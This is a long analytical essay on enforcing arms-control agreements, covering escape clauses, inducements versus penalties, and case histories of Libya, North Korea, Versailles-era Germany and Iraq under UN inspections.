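Some scholars of treaty design would build flexibility into an agreement from the start. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that states unsure how an agreement will divide the gains between them may prefer one that expires after a fixed period, so that they can renegotiate it in light of experience. This is more useful the greater their uncertainty. It is less useful when much of the variation in results has causes other than the agreement ("noise"), because the parties then find it hard to learn how the agreement is working.

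Early American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had no end date, but America's European allies worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, they insisted on an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the treaty's members made it permanent.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos also tested the argument on a random sample of agreements and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit an agreement's duration. This is evidence about how governments write agreements, not about whether they comply with flexible agreements more than rigid ones.

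Another option is an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without violating the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that set tariffs while facing unpredictable pressure from domestic firms. A strict agreement may collapse when the pressure is unusually high. With an escape clause, a government can raise a tariff temporarily, accept a burden such as compensating its trading partner, and then return to the agreement. Governments use the clause constantly if this burden is too light and break the agreement instead if it is too heavy.

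The payoffs used earlier to calculate penalties also suggest how much a state should lose by using an escape clause. In an ordinary year, cheating gains the state 2, while a two-year penalty after certain detection takes away a discounted 2 × 1.71 = 3.42, so the state complies. If a crisis raises the gain to 8, the state will violate the agreement despite the penalty. If it can instead use an escape clause and lose only 3, it will do so, and cooperation will resume the following year. It will not use the clause in an ordinary year, when it would lose 3 to gain 2. Any loss between 2 and 3.42 therefore works.

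If the other side detects only half of all violations, the expected loss from cheating falls to 1.71. No price for using the escape clause then works. If the price is above 1.71, a state will cheat secretly instead, and if it is lower, the state will use the clause every year. An escape clause therefore still needs detection and penalties.

Temporary exceptions are also harder to reverse in weapons agreements than in most trade agreements. A government can remove a temporary tariff, but it keeps what it learned from a weapons test. This may be one reason why the SALT agreements, as Rosendorff and Milner note, had no escape clauses of this kind. Arms treaties more often let a state withdraw completely if events threaten its "supreme interests".

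Flexible terms suit some parties more than others. A state that expects to become stronger gives up more by accepting terms that make exit difficult, according to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*. Such a state should therefore prefer an agreement that is easy to leave or reopen, while a declining rival has reason to want one that binds both sides more tightly.

### Deliberate and repeated violations

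The managerial approach fits late paperwork and unclear wording much better than secret weapons programmes. A state that hides a banned weapon usually understands the rule and has the capacity to obey it. Ambiguity can even help such a state. Some observers thought that American silence about the Soviet radars 400 kilometres from the border encouraged Moscow to build the Krasnoyarsk radar much further inland. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about easy agreements also suggests that methods that work when states have little to gain from cheating may fail when they have a lot to gain.

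Chayes and Chayes reply that persuasion also exposes deliberate violators. An accused government has to explain itself, and the other parties examine its reasons. Once they have clarified the rule and offered help, the government can no longer claim that the rule was ambiguous or that it was unable to comply. It must then either comply or openly defy the treaty, which they think is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. They cite the Soviet Union's eventual admission about Krasnoyarsk and Iraq's repeated retreats in confrontations with inspectors. They still allow coercion in egregious cases.

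Their examples suggest that coercion matters more for weapons than their general theory implies. They credit American pressure in the 1970s with stopping South Korea and Taiwan from building plants to extract plutonium. They also mention that North Korea had recently accepted inspections under pressure. In March 1993, around the time their article appeared, North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

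The dispute over Russia's banned cruise missile is a harder test. The United States raised the issue with Russia in 2013, but the INF Treaty's commission did not formally meet about it until late 2016. The United States named the missile publicly only in late 2017 and never gave Russia its main evidence. Podvig and Woolf think this piecemeal approach made a settlement harder. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, blames the treaty's collapse partly on the neglect of the commission, though he accepts that nobody can know whether using it would have saved the treaty. Better consultation might have removed Russia's excuse that it lacked information. But Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the United States meant, so a misunderstanding cannot explain why the programme continued.

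A violator can also benefit from long consultations. In the earlier example, a two-year penalty deterred a state from cheating for one year if detection was certain. If the state can cheat for four years while a commission discusses the case, its discounted gain rises from 2 to 6.88, and the penalty counts for less because it starts later. The penalty must then last eight years to deter cheating. An interim freeze on the disputed activity would avoid most of this problem, much as the delay to the Soviet submarines did in 1976.

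### Telling a lapse from a breach

The choice between repair and punishment therefore depends on evidence about the violating government's intent. Other governments can rarely observe intent directly, but the disputes above suggest what evidence to look for.

| Evidence | Points to an honest lapse | Points to a deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of obligation | The state failed to complete a difficult task | The state did something it could easily have avoided |
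| Disclosure | It reported the problem itself | It hid the activity or lied about it |
| Explanation | Later intelligence supports it | Later intelligence contradicts it |
| Correction | It sets a deadline and meets it | It continues after promising to stop |
| Earlier disputes | The parties had never settled the meaning of the rule | The parties had already clarified the rule |

Incapacity can excuse a state for failing to do what an agreement requires much more easily than for doing what it forbids. As Chayes and Chayes observe, even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The late dismantling of Soviet launchers looks like a lapse rather than a deliberate violation, both because it was a failure to act and because the Soviet Union disclosed and corrected it.

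Checking a state's explanation for a suspected violation can take years. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building new silos that might have held banned missiles. Moscow said they were launch-control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

Evidence of a violation can remain ambiguous even after the activity stops. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar appeared to track ballistic missiles, which could have been a step towards a banned missile defence. According to the report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Moscow denied any such test, and the activity stopped soon after Washington complained. The Soviet Union might have stopped because it had been caught or merely to avoid a quarrel, so the halt does not show whether it had broken the rules. Repeated violations are more informative. If a state has agreed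 what a rule means, has received the help and time it needed, and then secretly breaks the rule again, none of the three sources of noncompliance explains its conduct.

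## The case for inducements

A government that secretly breaks a rule it understands and is able to obey presumably wants the weapon for a reason, such as protection from an enemy or income from exports. Supporters of inducements would address that reason directly. They argue that a state will stop when it gains more by stopping than by continuing, and that the other parties should be willing to offer that gain if doing so would burden them less than sanctions, a war or another nuclear-armed state. In *The politics of positive incentives in arms control*, Bernauer and Ruloff (1999) ask whether it makes sense to "buy" cooperation in this way, and their cases include Ukraine and North Korea.

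Inducements can look cheap next to the alternatives. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, puts the cost of the reactors and fuel promised to North Korea in the Agreed Framework of 1994 at about $5 billion. The American commander in Korea had estimated that a ground war would cost all sides over $1 trillion, and estimates of American losses alone were about $100 billion. Given those American losses, the United States could have paid the full $5 billion itself and still expected to save money if the deal lowered the chance of war by more than five percentage points.

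Threats can still be less of a burden than inducements. Drezner observes that a threat burdens the enforcer when it fails and has to be carried out, while an inducement does so when it succeeds and has to be delivered. An enforcer that is confident its threats will work should therefore use them, and the case for inducements is strongest with states that don't respond to threats.

In *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (1997), Leon Sigal, an American writer on nuclear diplomacy, criticises what he calls a "crime-and-punishment" strategy, in which Washington tried to prove North Korea's past violations and then threatened sanctions. He argues that punishing old violations would not have stopped future plutonium production, and that cutting off trade would have given North Korea another reason to want a bomb. He favours reciprocal concessions. His later article *North Korea Is No Iraq* (2002)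 describes North Korea as playing tit-for-tat, cooperating when Washington cooperated and retaliating when Washington broke its word. If he is right, punishing the retaliation invites more of it. Many people in Washington saw the same behaviour as blackmail.

### When a weapons programme becomes a bargaining chip

American allies have also bargained with the prospect of a bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites a 1975 US intelligence assessment that found West Germany, Italy, Australia and South Korea had all used that prospect to seek military help and defence commitments. Japan used it when negotiating the return of Okinawa.

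A government that wants concessions in return for not building a weapon has to convince the other side that it could build the weapon if refused, and that it won't if the concessions are granted. Each technical advance makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Volpe concludes that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb's core. After that, the state must do more to prove its good intentions, and the programme is harder to reverse. Volpe applies the argument to Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran in a later book, *Leveraging Latency*.

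This gives the payer a reason to make an offer early, but at that stage it is hard to tell which governments would go on to build a weapon.

### Lump sums and flows

Suppose that a state loses 2 per period, in security or income, by stopping, and that it can restart whenever it likes. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, its loss from stopping for good is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which adds up to 20. A single payment of 20 would cover that loss but give the state no reason to stay stopped, because once it has the money, restarting gains it 2 in every period and loses it nothing.

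Now suppose the payer instead offers 2.5 per period, and pays only after inspectors confirm that the programme is still stopped. The state is better off by 0.5 in each period it complies, and loses that gain if it restarts. These payments cost the payer 25 in today's terms, a quarter more than the lump sum, but they give the state a continuing reason to comply.

This works only if the state believes the payer will keep paying. If it thinks each payment has an 80% chance of arriving, a promised 2.5 is worth 2, and the state gains nothing by complying. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the payer has to promise more than 4. A payer with a record of breaking promises must therefore offer more for the same restraint.

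The inspections matter too, but they need not be perfect. A state that secretly restarts for one period gains 2. If the payer withholds only that period's payment of 2.5 when it catches the state, it has to catch at least 80% of violations to deter them. If it stops paying for good, the state also loses its future gains of 0.5 per period, which are worth 4.5 today. That brings its total loss to 7, so catching two violations in seven is enough. But a payer that badly wants the programme stopped may not carry out this threat, because ending the payments leaves the state free to resume.

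Real offers often mix lump sums and flows. Sigal reports that in 2000 the Clinton administration was prepared to arrange $200–300 million a year in investment and aid as part of a deal on North Korea's missiles, which would have been a flow. A nuclear power station is closer to a lump sum once it is running, although a supplier that controls its fuel keeps some influence.

### Hold-up on both sides

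Either side can exploit a deal after making it, which economists call hold-up. The recipient can demand more for the same concession. If keeping the programme stopped is worth 6 per period to the payer, the recipient can threaten to restart it unless its payment rises from 2.5 to 4, and later to 5. Each time, giving in is better for the payer than letting the programme resume. The George H. W. Bush administration had a similar worry about North Korea. According to Sigal, it did not want to pay for something North Korea had already promised under the NPT.

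Once the state has given up the capability, the payer can reduce its payments. Suppose restarting was worth 20 to the state before it dismantled its plants, and rebuilding them would cost 15. Restarting is now worth only 5, so the payer can cut its payments from 2.5 to just over 0.5 per period and the state will still not find it worthwhile to rebuild. If rebuilding would cost more than 20, the payer can stop paying altogether.

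Terms that protect one side of a deal tend to expose the other. A state that keeps its plants can retaliate if the other side fails to deliver the promised benefits, but it can also use the plants to demand more. Sigal says that North Korea kept its nuclear option open to make Washington honour the Agreed Framework, and he shows that Washington delivered some of its promised benefits late. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether a state is protecting itself against a broken promise or preparing to demand more.

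The ability to restart may even help bring about a deal. In a statistical study of how states begin and abandon nuclear programmes, Jones found that existing nuclear capability makes a state more likely to give up its programme, because restarting would be easier. That capability also makes the decision easier to undo.

The example suggests combining a lump sum with regular payments. The payer could give the state 15, the cost of rebuilding its plants, when it destroys them, and then a little over 0.5 per period for as long as it does not rebuild. The state would receive slightly more than the 20 it gives up, and the payer would have a reason to keep paying. Dividing the destruction and the lump sum into small steps would limit what either side could lose if the other defaulted. Knowledge is harder to deal with, because scientists remember how to build what inspectors have destroyed, which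 makes starting again cheaper.

### Moral hazard

Paying violators might also create more of them. A government that has no need of a weapon could start a programme in order to be paid to stop. Let q be the chance that a violation leads to a deal, V the value of that deal to the violator, and E the expected cost of the violation, including the programme itself and any penalties that come before the deal. Violation pays if

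q × V > E

To a state that does not care about the weapon itself, 2.5 per period is worth the full 25. If it sees a 40% chance of a deal, it expects to receive 10, so it gains by starting any programme with an expected cost below 10. Other governments that watch a violator get paid may raise their own estimates of q. (Drezner uses "moral hazard" more narrowly, for cases where the payer cannot observe what the recipient does and the recipient can falsely claim to have kept its side of the deal.)

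One reply is that states rarely begin expensive nuclear projects just to have something to trade. Volpe accepts this, but shows that governments bargain with programmes they started for other reasons. For example, a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators said that after the country's secret nuclear work was exposed, they tried from 2003 to turn threats into opportunities and get the largest concessions they could. So even if inducements create few new programmes, they can encourage governments to keep existing ones longer or demand larger concessions.

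A stronger reply is that when the inducement is relief from sanctions imposed because of the violation, as in the 2015 deal with Iran, the violator only recovers what it had before. It has gained little compared with a state that never broke the rules, and it has suffered the sanctions in the meantime. This reply depends on someone having imposed a penalty first. Drezner expects that adversaries will normally use threats or sanctions before making any offer.

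Supporters can also point out that a violator offered nothing may well finish its bomb. There is little evidence that rewarding a violator leads other states to copy it, just as there is little evidence that states copy violators that go unpunished. An offer can also make it easier for a leader who values the weapon as a status symbol to back down. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Think positive* argues that aid or diplomatic recognition would let North Korea's Kim Jong-un gain something without appearing to give in to pressure.

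### When governments offer inducements, and when they work

Drezner examined 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by promising aid or threatening to withdraw it. The United States made threats in 123 cases and offers in 68, and 51 of the offers succeeded. Democracies accepted 26 of 30 offers, and other states accepted 25 of 38. The success rate of offers is encouraging for supporters of inducements, but the concessions were of many kinds, and giving up a weapons programme is harder than making most of them. Governments also tend to make offers when they expect them to be accepted.

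Drezner attributes the pattern to the difficulty of making bargains between states. Inducements work best if each side can see what the other is doing and has some way to hold it to its promise. Democracies are more open, and their leaders suffer politically for breaking commitments. International organisations help by collecting information and by bringing the same governments together repeatedly, so a state that cheats loses later deals. A private bargain with a closed dictatorship has few of these advantages.

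He also points out that the states most willing to accept inducements are the ones that others are least willing to offer them to. A state that expects frequent conflict with a rival will resist the rival's threats, since giving in would weaken it in later disputes, but it will readily accept an inducement. The rival doesn't want to strengthen an enemy, so it usually offers one only after coercion has failed. With a friendly state, threatening to cut existing aid is often cheaper than offering an inducement.

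South Korea illustrates the second case. In 1971 the United States agreed to $1.5 billion in military aid over five years to calm South Korean fears about American troop withdrawals, but South Korea still pursued nuclear weapons. In 1975 American officials threatened, among other things, to withhold about $500 million in loans and loan guarantees, and by January 1976 South Korea had cancelled its purchase of a plant to extract plutonium. Aid became effective only when the United States made it conditional on stopping the programme.

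A later comparison, Reardon's *Nuclear Bargaining* (2010), is more favorable to inducements. Reardon studied South Korea, North Korea and Libya and found that inducements succeeded in all three, while sanctions succeeded only in South Korea and led to escalation in the other two. Three cases are too few to settle whether inducements work better than sanctions. North Korea is also a doubtful success, since it had tested two nuclear devices by the time Reardon finished the study.

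### Libya

Libya is the best case for inducements. It belonged to the NPT but had been secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. On 19 December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to eliminate his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and his longer-range missiles, and to admit inspectors immediately.

Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* traces the agreement through three periods of American policy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration relied on sanctions and force, including air strikes in 1986. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and the United States and Britain held Libya responsible. UN sanctions added to the pressure in the 1990s. Libya moderated some of its conduct but kept its weapons programmes. In April 1999 it handed over two Lockerbie suspects, the UN suspended its sanctions, and secret talks with the United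 States and Britain began the next month.

Martin Indyk, who led the American side, wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. Washington wanted to settle Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it. Meanwhile, Libya received two advanced centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, in 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later supplied a bomb design. In September 2002 President George W. Bush reportedly accepted a proposal from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to normalise relations with Libya in return for a weapons deal. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion. In October the United States and its allies seized a cargo of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts into its weapons sites. Washington began easing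 its own sanctions in April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September.

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's agreement, which Cheney stressed had come within days of Saddam Hussein's capture. Indyk replied that Libya had made its offer four years before the war. Both sides had policies to defend. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force played a part but was probably not the most important factor. They put more weight on Libya's need for American technology and investment to revive its oil industry. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts.

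The purchases after 1999 are evidence against the view that rewards alone persuaded Libya to give up its programme. Libya was willing to discuss giving it up while still expanding it, and opened its sites only after the seizure showed how much the other side knew. But the invasion can't explain the 1999 offer. The effects of pressure and reward are also hard to separate, because the main material reward was the end of American sanctions. Reardon's finding that sanctions failed in Libya is therefore a weaker argument against penalties than it seems, since without sanctions there would have been much less to offer.

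Qaddafi also wanted a promise that the United States and Britain would not try to overthrow him. Libyan negotiators asked for this repeatedly, and it was one of the last obstacles to the December agreement. Jentleson and Whytock call the assurances "absolutely crucial". Some American officials favoured regime change, including John Bolton, then an under secretary of state. British officials persuaded the White House to keep Bolton off the negotiating team.

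In March 2011, after an uprising began in Libya, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. A NATO-led air campaign helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and they killed him in October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) argues that NATO aimed mainly to remove his government. The intervening governments said they were protecting civilians, and the weapons deal had not entitled Qaddafi to suppress a revolt however he chose. Keeping his weapons programme would probably not have saved him. American intelligence had believed that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but later judged that it had overestimated the programme. Other rulers could still conclude that assurances offer little protection once a state has disarmed.

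North Korea's foreign ministry drew that lesson in public within days of the first air strikes, calling the 2003 bargain a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. When Bolton, by then national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, the North Korean government rejected the comparison and pointed to Qaddafi's fate. These statements are weak evidence that events in Libya changed North Korean policy, because North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009. The intervention also did not make all later deals impossible. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but it kept part of its capacity to enrich uranium. A government that doubts the other side's assurances has good reason to insist on keeping some capacity, though doing so also makes it easier for that government to demand better terms later.

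## Can penalties be kept up? Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991

A government that has just lost a war can rarely insist on keeping part of its arsenal. Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 accepted disarmament terms written by the victors, who had forces nearby to enforce them. These are favourable cases for the penalties school because the victors had ample means to punish violations. They are also hard cases, because Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to violate terms that others force on them, especially if the war leaves the old leadership in place. Much of Germany's military leadership kept its position, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

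### Disarming Germany

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000. It banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons, and abolished conscription and the General Staff. Soldiers had to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by training men quickly and discharging them. The treaty presented these limits as a first step towards disarmament by all nations. The other powers never followed, which gave German officials a good argument for revising the terms.

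Three Allied control commissions supervised Germany's disarmament on land, at sea and in the air. Their members could go "to any point whatever in German territory", and Germany had to pay the commissions' costs. The military commission alone cost it 21.8 million gold marks, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, reports that this commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men to cover the whole country. German liaison officers delayed visits or failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. The commissions could not punish obstruction and had to ask the Allied governments to act.

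Even so, by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more military equipment than Germany owned at the start of the war, and by 1924 inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories.

The German army meanwhile worked around the treaty. It re-created the General Staff as a "Troops Office" and supported private paramilitary groups. The arms firm Krupp developed tanks that it called tractors. Other work moved abroad. The treaty barred Germany from importing or exporting arms, but German firms could still make them in other countries. Krupp made guns in Sweden and the Netherlands. The German navy subsidised a submarine design office in The Hague, and Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans run the sea trials of submarines built to German designs.

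Germany's most important foreign partner in rearming was the Soviet Union. In March 1922 the German army signed a preliminary contract for the Junkers company to build aircraft there. Many plans for arms production failed because of Soviet economic difficulties, but the training was valuable. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk, where German manufacturers also tested their prototypes, and the two armies ran a joint centre for tank warfare at Kazan. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the cooperation in a speech to parliament, but the Allied inspectors left on schedule the following month.

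Historians disagree about how much the evasions mattered. In February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army's illegal stocks included about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. The army had enough ammunition for a single day's battle, and no tanks or gas weapons. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions before 1933 did little to increase Germany's strength and did not speed up after the inspectors left. Koch and colleagues think the evasions did speed up and laid the foundation for Hitler's rearmament. The two studies partly measure different things. In 1931 the army had only ten tanks in operation and 70 aircraft, but such totals leave out the trained pilots and tested designs that made it easier for Hitler to rearm after 1933.

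### Occupation as a penalty

At a conference in Spa in July 1920, the Allies gave Germany until January 1921 to cut its army to 100,000 men and threatened occupation if it did not. Germany reached that number by about the deadline. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations and unfinished disarmament. A new German government accepted their terms and had carried out most of the disarmament clauses by the autumn.

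Britain and France agreed on these threats only with difficulty, because they read the same evidence differently. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, argued that the German government wanted to comply but could not control events. His French counterpart, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was cheating. The inspectors could not settle whether the violations were lapses or deliberate breaches. One of the military commission's three branch heads reported that Germany was broadly carrying out the treaty, while another reported that its officials were delaying on purpose. In June the Allies edited a joint statement on Germany, replacing an accusation of "bad faith" with a reference to a "lack of goodwill".

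France and Britain also had different interests. France had suffered most of the war's destruction in the west and wanted every clause of the treaty carried out. Britain worried less about a German revival than about a communist revolution in Germany and French domination of Europe. It feared that a long occupation would bring down Germany's new democracy.

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, without British support, to punish Germany for missing reparations payments. Germany responded by refusing to admit French and Belgian disarmament inspectors. The British would not continue without them, so inspections, the Allies' main means of checking for disarmament violations, stopped almost entirely until September 1924.

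The Allies then found a less drastic penalty. Under the treaty, they were to leave the northern part of the Rhineland, the German border region they had occupied since the war, in January 1925 if Germany had kept its terms. Inspectors began a new round of visits, almost 800 in the first six weeks, and found that it had not, so the Allies stayed. In October Krupp at last began to demolish its large gun-making plants. By November the Allied military committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, until then Germany's harshest critic, saw "genuine efforts" to disarm and only three remaining disputes.

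Postponing a withdrawal was easier than sending troops somewhere new, since the Allies only had to leave their troops in place. The penalty's effect is hard to judge because relations were improving at the same time. In October 1925 Germany, France, Britain and others negotiated the Locarno Pact, which guaranteed Germany's western borders. The Allies finished withdrawing from the northern zone in January 1926 without waiting for Germany to settle the three disputes. Over the following year Germany made little progress on them, and the inspectors found new violations.

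### Withdrawal and the 1935 naval agreement

The last control commission closed on 31 January 1927. The Spectator (1927) reported that Germany had formally fulfilled its disarmament obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that Foch's announcement of this was untrue and that Foch knew it. It nonetheless said the Allies were right to accept the announcement, because Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. That was a reasonable judgement of German strength in 1927, but accepting the announcement left nobody in a position to respond if Germany later changed course.

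Responsibility passed to the League of Nations, whose council could order an investigation in Germany by majority vote. The council never ordered one, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*. The League's only case under the peace treaties' investigation rules concerned five railway wagons of machine-gun parts bound for Hungary in 1928.

The Allies failed to act even though they were well informed. In August 1933, a few months after Hitler took power, France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. British military intelligence agreed with about 90% of it. But the Foreign Office avoided replying for months because it hoped to bring Germany into a general disarmament treaty and feared that an accusation would wreck the talks. In January 1934 it warned that taking the matter to the League would cause "a direct conflict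 between our two countries", and France apparently gave up. Burns and Urquidi argue that either the British policy of accommodation or the French policy of compulsion might have worked if the Allies had followed it consistently. Nobody can test this, and accommodation would have had poor prospects with Hitler, who wanted far more than relief from Versailles.

In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription for an army of 36 divisions. In April Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in Italy and agreed to oppose further breaches. In June Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany, which set these limits in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935):

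| | Versailles, 1919 | Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 36 surface warships of limited size | 35% of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets |
| Submarines | None | 45% of Commonwealth submarine tonnage, or up to 100% after notice and "friendly discussion" |

Under Versailles, replacements for Germany's 36 warships could total at most 108,000 tons. The Commonwealth fleets came to about 1.2 million tons in 1935, so the new ratio allowed Germany about 420,000 tons, nearly four times as much. The agreement also legalised a breach already under way. By 1934 Germany had smuggled parts for 12 submarines into its naval base at Kiel, where they awaited assembly.

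Britain had a case for signing, since it was not going to enforce the old limits and a ceiling of 35% was better than none. But the United Press Association reported that British officials said the agreement would stand whatever other powers thought of it. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, notes that the agreement embittered relations between Britain and France when they most needed unity, and calls it an important first step in appeasement. Both governments had described the ratio as permanent, but Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939, claiming that it had always depended on a friendly British policy.

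### Resolution 687 and the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out early the next year. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had 15 days to declare its holdings. Inspectors from a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would supervise the destruction of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

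The resolution promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons terms. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so the United States alone could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Even if Iraq complied, no rule like snapback protected it from such a veto.

Iraq's first declarations concealed its work on enriching uranium and its entire biological weapons programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of its hidden stockpile, which it admitted only in March 1992. The destruction was itself a violation because no inspectors were present, and it left Iraq with little proof of what it had destroyed.

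UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its inspectors also traced large imports of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 they got Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

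Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This was largely true, but the inspectors had good reason to doubt it, since Iraq had just admitted to four years of false declarations. Each later admission made Iraq's account more complete but also made its denials harder to believe.

### The coalition divides

Sanctions severely harmed ordinary Iraqis, and by the mid-1990s this was weakening support for them. The Council responded with the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods under UN control. Exports began in December 1996 with a limit of $2 billion every six months. The Council raised the limit in 1998 and removed it in 1999.

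Oil-for-Food made sanctions easier to defend but also helped Saddam endure them. A UN-appointed inquiry led by the American banker Paul Volcker later found that Saddam's government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. The government also chose its own trading partners and favoured companies from friendly states, particularly Russia and France, which both had Council vetoes. Koch and colleagues observe that, after a few years, several Council members wanted to return to normal and profitable relations with Iraq. In October 1997, Russia, France and China abstained when the Council threatened travel bans on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections.

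The inspectors also gave the Council different assessments. UNSCOM's last chairman, Richard Butler, stressed what Iraq had failed to do, while the head of the IAEA put more emphasis on its compliance. Koch and colleagues point out that the two may have applied different standards, or that Iraq may simply have been more open about its nuclear programme after Kamel's defection.

Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The bombing damaged some military sites, but no inspector returned for almost four years. The press then reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, which made the commission harder to revive. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Russia, France and China abstained again, and Iraq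 refused to let UNMOVIC in.

Iraq admitted inspectors again in November 2002, after the Council unanimously gave it a "final opportunity" and while American forces were gathering in the region. This time they could enter presidential palaces, and in March 2003 Iraq began to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles, but it could not reconcile Iraq's accounts of its weapons. For example, Iraq had declared that it used about 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number as about 13,000. The missing 6,500 could have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Without the records, neither side could show whether Iraq had hidden the bombs or miscounted them. The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded on 20 March, without the Council's approval.

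### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US government set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. Duelfer, who led it in its final months, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile by the end of 1991, most of it in July. Searchers recovered a few old chemical munitions in 2004 and thought that more might turn up. According to the Acronym Institute, they found no proof of biological weapons stocks after 1991, though Iraq had kept some production capacity that it hoped to pass off as civilian. Duelfer told the US Senate that Iraq had also ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Iraq's ability to restart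 that programme declined steadily afterwards.

These findings are the best evidence for the penalties school in either case. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, even during nearly four years without inspectors, and attributed this to Iraq's wish to have sanctions lifted. In an earlier report, which openDemocracy quotes, the group credited the 1991 war, the 1998 bombing, sanctions and inspections together with reducing Iraq's ability to make such weapons. The evidence cannot separate their effects, but most of the destruction came within months of the ceasefire, well before the 1998 bombing or the cumulative effects of sanctions. The later penalties did more to stop Iraq from rebuilding its arsenal than to eliminate the original one.

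The penalties did not change what Saddam wanted. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he never abandoned his intention to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended and conditions were right. According to the Acronym Institute, Duelfer called the disarmament "a tactical retreat".

### Why Iraq did not give a credible account

Iraq continued to face penalties for its banned weapons after it had given them up. One explanation is that Saddam saw no point in a full confession because the United States would block sanctions relief anyway. He had reason to think so. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, President Bill Clinton's secretary of state, rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to end them. Clinton signed a law making the replacement of Saddam's government official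 American policy in October 1998, on the same day that Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM.

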